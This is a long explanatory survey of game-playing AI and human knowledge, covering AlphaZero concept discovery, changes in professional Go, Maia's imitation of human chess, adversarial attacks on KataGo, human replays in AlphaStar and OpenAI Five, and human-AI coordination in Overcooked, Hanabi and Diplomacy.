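Probing can find only concepts that people have already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people might lack. They started with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

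In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a worse line that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the two:

minimise Σ|v_i|, such that v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t at every step t

Here z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the network's activations t moves into the chosen line and the rejected line. The inequality requires the chosen line to score at least as high on the concept as the rejected line at every move. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

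This gave many candidates. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct v more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27% of those left.

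Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each player was given three or four. They first worked on a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally worked on new ones. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
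|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' combined score on the puzzles rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain. All four players studied the solutions, so there was no comparison group. Some of the gain could have come from learning to expect strange moves, although the researchers think players this experienced already look for them.

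In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice leaves White better because Black's pawn has moved; otherwise White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four afterwards.

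The grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's plans and partly reproduce them. The concepts behind those plans still have no names, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples. The researchers concede that it isn't obvious what the examples of a concept have in common.

### How professionals' Go changed

The grandmaster study had four participants, but for Go there is evidence from a whole profession. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move KataGo would have chosen, and turned the comparison into an index of move quality. Quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory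 in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

Players also departed from earlier games sooner. In each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game in the collection. Before 2016, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower on the index than other moves. Afterwards, they scored only 0.09 points lower.

Memorising the programs' whole-board sequences cannot fully explain the rise in move quality. Quality rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among replies to opponents' moves that KataGo would not have played. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence by move 21. These results are weaker evidence against memorised corner patterns, which can recur in positions that are new as a whole. KataGo also judged the moves, so a player who adopted its style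 would score well even where that style was no better.

*Computers and chess masters* describes two other studies that help identify the cause. The article reports that decisions began to improve when a free engine based on deep learning came out in early 2017, and that younger players improved more than older ones. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Having a program to study with therefore seems to have mattered more than seeing AlphaGo win. But the 2017 engine came out before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, so self-taught programs can't explain all of the improvement.

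The change also makes human-likeness harder to measure. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, so a program can come to look more human because people have started to play like it.

### Predicting what people will play

In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network matched professionals' moves only slightly less often than a network trained on human games. The gap is larger for ordinary chess players. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the versions of Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and the best version of Leela matched 46%. The researchers then trained nine networks of Leela's type, called Maia, each on 12 million online human games between players in a different rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The Maia networks matched between 46% and nearly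 53% of moves, and each did best on players close to its own band.

Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did, even though 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength.

The training games may not account for Maia's whole lead, because Maia also chooses its moves without a search. When the researchers added a search of only ten simulations, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. A search finds better moves than the network's first choice, but people often don't play those moves.

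*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the current version, Maia-3. It matched the player's move in 57.1% of the 884,049 positions in a newer test set, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. No program could get close to 100%, since players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

Monroe and colleagues also trained their network design on self-play games for use in Leela, where it added more than 100 Elo points. The same design can therefore imitate people or beat them, depending largely on whose moves it learns from.

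Maia-3's training data left out moves made after a player had fallen below 30 seconds on the clock. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, put such moves back and gave the network the time each player had left. On games from May 2026, the network matched 56.2% of players' moves, compared with 55.5% for an otherwise similar network without the clock times. When players had less than 5% of their time left, the gap grew to 2.45 percentage points. Players blundered on 11.6% of moves in those positions, and the network with clock times blundered on 11.4%. The network without them blundered on 9.5%, too few to imitate hurried players accurately.

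### Go programs that lose to weak play

Self-taught Go programs also make mistakes that hardly any person would make. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained the adversary again.

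The next adversary learned the "cyclic attack", using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

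People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several leading programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games in one test against a network from May 2023. But further training restored much of the adversary's success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table gives the results of cyclic attacks trained against each defender:

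| Defender | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on cyclic positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

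The nine rounds alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had met, but a newly trained one still won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations a move. At 4,096 simulations, the new adversary won only 4%, so the defence made attacks harder. Another adversary found a completely different weakness in the December 2023 network. The network would give away two stones for nothing and then be unable to recapture because of the rule against repeating a position.

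### Would human games have helped?

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches and might judge large groups badly. The transformer doesn't work that way, but it lost too. Tseng and colleagues therefore consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side tries to capture a ring or learns to protect one.

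Even if that explanation is right, training on human games might not have fixed the problem. Strong players seldom let anyone capture a huge ring of stones, so their game records may contain few examples. People avoid the mistake because they can count the empty points next to a group of any shape. A network that copied their moves could still fail to learn this general method.

The failed defences also suggest that missing examples were only part of the problem. KataGo's developers gave it hand-written examples of the positions it misjudged, and it learned to handle those but remained vulnerable to variations that people find no harder.

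Neither study compares a self-taught program with one that started from human games. The attack also works against the Chinese programs FineArt and Golaxy, but they are closed-source, so those results can't establish whether starting from human games affects a program's vulnerability. Researchers could test this by training the same program with and without human games, then spending the same amount of computation attacking each version.

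For future defences, Tseng and colleagues suggest more efficient ways of generating many different attacks, or training methods that expose a program to a wider range of strategies. DeepMind used one such method for StarCraft II, training a population of players against one another.

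## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and the limits of self-play exploration, 2019

In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in StarCraft II, but unlike AlphaZero it relied on human games throughout its training. The same year, OpenAI beat the Dota 2 world champions with a program that had not learned from human replays. A program is unlikely to find a good strategy by chance in either video game, and the two teams solved this problem with different kinds of human help.

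### What changed from Go

In StarCraft II, two players each choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, put up buildings and train armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe several difficulties that Go does not have:

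- Players see enemy units only when their own units are close enough.
- Both sides act at the same time. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, and the clock does not stop while a player thinks.
- An action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. This gives about 10²⁶ possibilities at each step, compared with about 250 in Go.
- Strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program can keep changing its strategy without getting better overall.

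AlphaStar also had no tree search, which would have needed an accurate model of the game. In AlphaGo Zero, search gave the network better move probabilities to learn from in every position, while AlphaStar's main reward came only once a game, from the final result.

### Three uses of human replays

Vinyals and colleagues give an example of why trial and error fails here. Suppose a program has learned to build ground units and handle them well. If it tries air units, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so reinforcement learning will make it less likely to build them. To discover their value, the program would have to build air units and use them skilfully over thousands of steps, which almost never happens through random variation. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a feedback loop in which a program drops a strategy that needs practice, and the lack of practice makes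 the strategy look even worse.

AlphaStar used human replays in three ways to avoid this.

1. *Starting weights.* A policy for each race learned to imitate human actions from 971,000 replays by roughly the top 22% of players. The developers then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This raised its win rate against the game's built-in "elite" program from 87% to 96% in games between two Protoss players.

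2. *A penalty for drifting away.* During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar paid a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of the human-trained policy. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be written as

   KL = Σ_a p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

   where p is the human-trained policy, q is the current one, and the sum runs over the possible actions. Suppose the human-trained policy chooses air units 5% of the time and ground units 95%. If the current policy cuts air units to 1%, the penalty is 0.04. At 0.1% it is 0.15, and at 0.0001% it is 0.49. The current policy can change its preferences cheaply, but it pays more and more for abandoning something that people do.

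3. *Human build orders.* The developers took a summary, called z, from each replay. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. In some training games, AlphaStar received a z from a random human game and earned extra reward for following it. For the build order, the reward depended on the number of additions, deletions and replacements that would turn AlphaStar's list into the human one. Each of these extra rewards was active only a quarter of the time.

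AlphaGo's self-play policy had used human games only as a starting point. AlphaStar continued to use human play until the end of training, through a penalty for departing from it and build orders taken from human games. DeepMind did this mainly to help exploration, although other researchers later kept policies close to human play so that the policies could cooperate with people.

### A league of opponents

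Human replays gave AlphaStar a range of strategies, but ordinary self-play could still cycle through the same ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a program mostly plays rock, later versions learn paper, then scissors, then rock again. One remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the program against all earlier versions equally often, but this wastes many games on opponents it already beats.

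AlphaStar played difficult opponents more often. The probability of playing an opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the program's chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive number that sets how strongly training concentrates on the hardest opponents. With p = 2 and three opponents that the program beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games, respectively.

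The developers also trained programs whose job was to find weaknesses. The league had three types of player:

- *Main agents*, one for each race, had to beat everyone. They played about a third of their games against current main agents and the rest against earlier players in the league.
- *Main exploiters* trained only to beat the main agents. After joining the league, they went back to the human-trained policy and started again.
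- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They had a 25% chance of going back to the human-trained policy each time they added a copy to the league.

Human data therefore also gave the exploiters new starting points. Twelve players trained at once, each on 32 TPUs for 44 days, or about 46 TPU-years in total. Copies saved during training brought the league to almost 900 players.

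In a smaller experiment, main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as the main agents' usual mixture of self-play and games against difficult past opponents. But plain self-play led to more forgetting, which the ratings barely showed. Its agents won an average of 46% of games against the earlier version they struggled with most, compared with 71% for agents trained on the mixture.

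Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter among the league's Protoss players, but only about 200 among the main agents. The main agents mostly improved on their earlier versions rather than cycling through the same strategies.

### AlphaStar against human players

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's public server, which gives players a rating similar to Elo. The developers limited how fast AlphaStar could act and made it move a camera around the map as people do.

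After imitation alone, AlphaStar's average rating across the three races was 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. After 27 days of league training, it was in the top 0.5%. The final version, after 44 days, was rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. It was above 99.8% of ranked players and reached Grandmaster, the game's top division, with all three races. It won 61 of its 90 final games.

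In these results, AlphaStar beat strong players who did not know what they were facing. The developers say the results don't show how well it would do against someone who could study it and play it repeatedly. Researchers who later examined its published games found one in which an opponent hid a worker. AlphaStar ignored the worker and then lost to an attack with workers and defensive buildings.

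Even after so much training on human games, AlphaStar played differently from people, not just faster. DeepMind quotes the professional player Diego Schwimer calling its play "unimaginably unusual". The penalty seems to have kept human options available without forcing AlphaStar to combine them as people do.

### Removing the human replays

Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of human data by adding one use of it at a time. They ran this experiment on one map, with Protoss against Protoss and no exploiters:

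| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the human-trained weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0, the built-in "very easy" program scores 418, and the elite program scores 603. The version trained without human data had learned something, but it was still weaker than the "very easy" program.

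Starting from human play was not enough either. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitator without a penalty for straying from human play, and adding the penalty gained a further 380. This fits the developers' account of exploration, in which the imitator already knew many strategies and training without the penalty could narrow them to the few that were easiest to improve. The size of each gain depends on the order of the tests, though, and build orders might have added more than 140 points if the developers had introduced them before the penalty.

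The experiment also stopped after 10¹⁰ steps, or about 2.3 days at the speed of the main run, while the full league trained for 44 days. It therefore shows that human data made an enormous difference early in training, but not how strong a program without it would eventually have become. DeepMind writes that even a strong league would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. The score of 149 makes that plausible, but nobody tested it by running the full 44 days without replays.

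### How much imitation did later agents need?

Two Chinese teams built similar programs with far less computing power. Both used human replays, so neither repeated the test of removing them, but their results give some idea of how many replays such a program needs and whether replays alone are enough.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a Zerg program from Tencent. The program first learned to imitate 309,571 replays of human games, and the developers then copied AlphaStar's league as closely as they could. Their system processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, although it had started from human play and was still rewarded for following human build orders.

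The developers responded by adding more human knowledge. They made six subsets of the replays, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and trained a separate starting policy for exploiters on each. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations, such as which building to make after seeing enemy aircraft, and trained the policy towards the actions the rules gave. A human player can learn from the game's instructions which unit counters another and which buildings that unit requires, but a program needs a huge number of games to learn this because it may face the decision only once in thousands of steps.

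After 57 days of training, TStarBot-X beat two players from Master, the second-highest league, by 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters by 7–0 and 4–1.

Han and colleagues also ran a two-day experiment in which the rewards for following human build orders were always on. The program kept closer to the human openings but improved much more slowly.

*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a Terran program trained at the company inspir.ai. Versions trained to imitate 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays all peaked at just over 70% wins against the elite program. The players' skill made more difference than the number of games, since training on 17,173 replays from higher-rated players raised the peak to about 85%. The full collection did help once the developers used larger training batches, and the imitator won 97% after a final stage of training on games won by strong players.

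A few thousand games are therefore enough to gain most of the benefit of this kind of imitation, at least as measured against a fairly weak opponent. But in Terran games on its training map, the imitator won only 29% against the strongest built-in program, which sees the whole map and collects extra resources. After reinforcement learning, SCC won all 100 games.

In June 2020 SCC beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. In one match it landed large numbers of Vikings, which can fight in the air or on the ground. People seldom used this strategy, but some adopted it afterwards. Like AlphaStar, SCC started from human play but was not confined to familiar strategies.

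SCC needed no hand-written rules, so limited computing power can't fully explain why TStarBot-X needed them. The two programs used different races and networks, and Han and colleagues suspect that games between two Zerg players offer less variety. But SCC had the same trouble with exploration. Exploiters rewarded only for winning had great difficulty learning the reaper rush, an early attack that people often use. Wang and colleagues solved this by starting exploiters from the current main agent and rewarding them for following a chosen human strategy. The main agent then learned to defend against it.

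### OpenAI Five and the hand-made reward

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a character called a hero. Heroes collect gold and experience, buy items and fight, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Like StarCraft II, it runs in real time and hides most of the map. OpenAI's program chose about 20,000 actions in a typical game, each from an average of 8,000 to 80,000 possibilities, depending on the hero.

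*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five started from random weights and learned by self-play. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The only data it used from human games was how often people buy each item for a given hero, and this use was minor. Scripts bought the items, and in training they sometimes used these frequencies to choose substitutes.

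The developers wrote a detailed reward function instead of using replays. A win gave every hero 5 points, and a hero lost 1 point for dying. Each unit of gold earned 0.006 points, and heroes were also rewarded for experience, health and destroying enemy buildings. The developers chose these events because players generally agree that they are good or bad. Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes, so a thousand gold was worth 6 points at the start, more than a win, and about 2.2 points after 20 minutes.

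The reward also had to teach five heroes to cooperate. If ρ_i is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero received

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

The developers raised τ, which they called team spirit, from 0.3 to 1 during training. With τ at 0.3, a hero that earned 1 point while the team averaged 0.4 received 0.82. With τ at 1, every hero received 0.4. A low value helped at first because each hero's reward depended more on its own actions, which made it easier to learn which actions earned points.

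#### Help with exploration

OpenAI Five had a version of the air-unit problem with Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable reward. Early versions always lost to it and learned to stay away, so later versions that were strong enough to win would never have tried. The developers solved this by randomizing Roshan's health in the training games, so that even a weak team could sometimes kill it.

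During training, the five heroes controlled by OpenAI's Dota 2 system tended to move together, so OpenAI penalised them for leaving their assigned parts of the map. A later test found that the penalty had made little difference.

To see how much the detailed reward mattered, Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment that rewarded only the final result. On their rating scale, a gap of about 8 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of games. Random play scores 0, a simple scripted program about 105 and the version that beat the champions 254. The program trained only on results reached 155, but learned much more slowly than with the full reward. So it could learn the basics of Dota 2 without rewards for gold or towers, while AlphaStar's version without human data remained weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. But the Dota program still had its scripts, and 155 is far from championship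 level.

#### The price of the victory

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but without these the figure is still 99%.

The program won a restricted version of the game. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the developers removed items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts controlled which abilities it improved, which items it bought and carried, and how it used the courier that delivers them. The developers thought the program could have learned these decisions too, but they kept the scripts because the program was already good enough to win.

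Training took ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). At its peak, it used 1,536 graphics processors for learning alone. Much of the computing went into adapting the program to changes in the game and in its own design. The developers trained a new copy with the final settings in two months, using about a fifth of the computing, and it beat the original in over 98% of games.

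OpenAI Five played like people in many broad respects, such as giving most of the resources to its strongest heroes. But it moved heroes around the map more often and used items and abilities that people tend to save. The developers think their reward probably influenced its style, so the similarities don't show that self-play alone leads to human-like play.

### Exchanging one human input for another

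The four programs all used a good deal of human knowledge, but in different forms:

| Program | Human replays | Reward | Hand-written decisions | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 971,000 | Result, plus human build orders | None | All three races |
| TStarBot-X | 309,571 | Result, plus human build orders | Rules for critical situations, used in training | One race |
| SCC | 105,034 | Result, plus human build orders | None | One race |
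| OpenAI Five | None, apart from item statistics | Result, plus many events chosen by hand | Items, ability upgrades and courier | 17 of 117 heroes |

A program can learn from human replays which intermediate steps are worth trying. OpenAI trained without replays and supplied that information through the reward, the scripts and the altered training games instead. Removing one human input can therefore increase the need for another. This comparison is indirect, because the games differ and neither laboratory tried the other's approach. Training a version of AlphaStar with a detailed reward and no replays would have tested the point directly.

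AlphaGo Zero needed much less human guidance because it could learn from its own search. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could not search, so they relied more on people to steer them towards useful behaviour.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) tried another way to create StarCraft II players without replays. They gave language models a description of the game, access to it and an empty file, with no starter code, and had them write programs to play it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs to face the game's strongest built-in cheating opponent. They played 16 test games each and won 16, 5 and 12.

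The version of AlphaStar trained without human data could not match the weakest built-in opponent. The experiment with GPT-6 Astra also used no recordings of people playing, but the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, which probably includes advice on StarCraft and code for game-playing programs.

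## Diplomacy, Hanabi and Overcooked, 2019 to 2022

When OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 champions, one program controlled all five cooperating heroes. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested self-taught programs in games where they needed people's help. Programs that did very well with copies of themselves often did badly with human partners.

### Opponents and partners

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. In these games, an equilibrium strategy is also safe against any opponent. For example, a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random, each with equal probability, will break even on average against everyone. A program that gets close to an equilibrium through self-play therefore doesn't need to know how people play. Real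 programs can still fall short of an equilibrium, as the cyclic attack on KataGo showed.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small examples to show why partners differ from opponents. In the first, a program competes with a person and chooses a branch that guarantees it 3 points and gives it 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the second, the two share a reward, and the program chooses a branch worth 8 points if the person plays well but only 1 if the person makes a mistake.

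Coordination can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If both players choose the same lever, they score its value. Otherwise they score nothing.

Both players choosing the same lever is an equilibrium, whichever lever it is, because neither gains by switching alone. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers and always scores 1 when paired with itself. But if two developers each train a program this way, the two programs will choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that strangers can single out. Self-play can settle on a convention, which is a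 choice between equally good options, such as which side of the road to drive on, but other people and programs may have settled on a different one.

### Cooking with a human partner

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and serve the soup in a dish for 20 points. They have 400 steps to serve as many soups as they can. In one of the five kitchens, Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a narrow loop and block each other if they go in opposite directions.

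The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in two and trained an imitation model on each half, one to serve as a training partner and the other to stand in for people in tests. Self-play agents scored far lower with the stand-in than with copies of themselves, and struggled to match an agent trained only by imitation. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the first imitation model as its partner did much better with the stand-in.

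The researchers then paired 60 people with one type of agent each. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-taught agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But the researchers had excluded 41 games, many of them because the person seemed to be testing or obstructing the agent instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

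In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually moved in only one direction and collided with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited there while the person filled the other. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than in the tests with the stand-in.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The imitation model behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so it might have helped by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many different kitchens.

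### Compatibility without human data

Hu and colleagues tried to make self-play avoid arbitrary conventions. Their method, Other-Play, looks for the strategy

π* = argmax_π E_{φ∼Φ} J(π¹, φ(π²))

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies and J is their average score together. Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and E averages over a random relabelling φ from that set. In the lever game, a relabelling shuffles the nine 1-point levers, so a program that chooses one of them matches its partner only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is unaffected, and two players who choose it always score 0.9. Other-Play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever.

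The researchers applied this to Hanabi, a card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints about colour or number and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for up to 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. Because the five colours are interchangeable, the researchers shuffled them separately for each player during training.

Ordinary self-play agents scored 23.97 with the partners they had trained with but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play raised the score between agents from separate runs to 15.32. Adding a task in which the agent predicted whether its own cards were playable raised that score to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

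Twenty members of a board game club then played with the best Other-Play agent and with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same design, so success with unfamiliar programs doesn't guarantee success with people. Other-Play trains without human games, but people have to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

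Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, returned to Overcooked with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting weights and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of these frozen versions. Partners from separate runs followed different conventions, and the earlier versions were less skilled. The new agent and a model of human play together delivered an average of 10.6 soups, compared with 4.7 when the new agent was trained without the earlier versions.

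In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained with a human model (p < 0.001 for both). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to both, though the preference was barely significant against the agent trained with the human model (p = 0.047). That agent was a weak test of human data because its human model had learned from only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen.

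Training with varied partners helps only if some of them play the way people want to play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient choice. All the self-play partners learn to make it, so the Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with them spoils the plan of a person who wants to make tomato soup.

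Much of the difficulty in Overcooked may come from unfamiliar situations rather than conflicting conventions. Carroll and colleagues had thought this explanation unlikely, but later experiments gave it some support. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that self-play agents in Coordination Ring scored 200 to 220 points when paired with themselves, while many pairs of separately trained agents delivered only a few soups. After training on a wider range of states, every pair worked well together.

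Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that varied partners and varied environments both matter in training. In a simple task where two players had to meet at the same goal, self-play across many layouts prepared agents for new layouts but not for new partners. When the layout and partner were both new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. The researchers then combined many kitchens with many partners in Overcooked and tested six methods with 73 people. The combined method scored highest, even though it had never trained on the two test kitchens and four of the other methods had. None of the six methods trained on human games, so the study doesn't show whether human games would still help.

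### Diplomacy from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attacker's move, so allies have to anticipate each other. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages.

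In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a network to imitate more than 150,000 human games, then improved it by self-play. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA from random weights, without human games. On each turn, DORA's network proposed sets of orders, and a search one turn ahead looked for an approximate equilibrium among them. The network then learned from the result. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so DORA found new candidates by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in promising sets.

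In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. The players could play unlimited practice games against it. But a program trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of their games, so DORA was far from an equilibrium.

The researchers tested the seven-player version of Diplomacy by putting one program in a game with six copies of another. If all seven play equally well, each scores 14.3% on average. SearchBot, one of the other programs, had learned from human games.

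| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was therefore strong among copies of itself but below average among programs that played more like people. The two DORA runs used the same method and still did badly against each other, so lack of skill can't easily explain the result. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play reached different equilibria, and that a player used to one may do poorly in another.

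### Staying close to human play

The program that scored 36.3% had done best when the researchers kept using its original human-trained policy to propose moves during self-play and stopped training early. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced these measures with an explicit penalty. Each player i maximises

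u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ Σ_a π_i(a) log [π_i(a) / τ_i(a)]

The first term is the player's expected reward, given its own policy π_i and the other players' policies π_−i. The second is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π_i from τ_i, a fixed policy that imitates people. This penalty increases when the program favors actions that people rarely take, whereas AlphaStar's increased when the program abandoned actions that people do take.

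If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ), where u(a) is the action's expected reward. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the expected rewards are 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. The program chooses B 11% of the time with λ = 1, 23% of the time with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01. But if people chose B once in ten million times, a program with λ = 0.01 would choose it about 0.2% of the time. The program can therefore correct common human mistakes while mostly avoiding moves that no human ally would expect.

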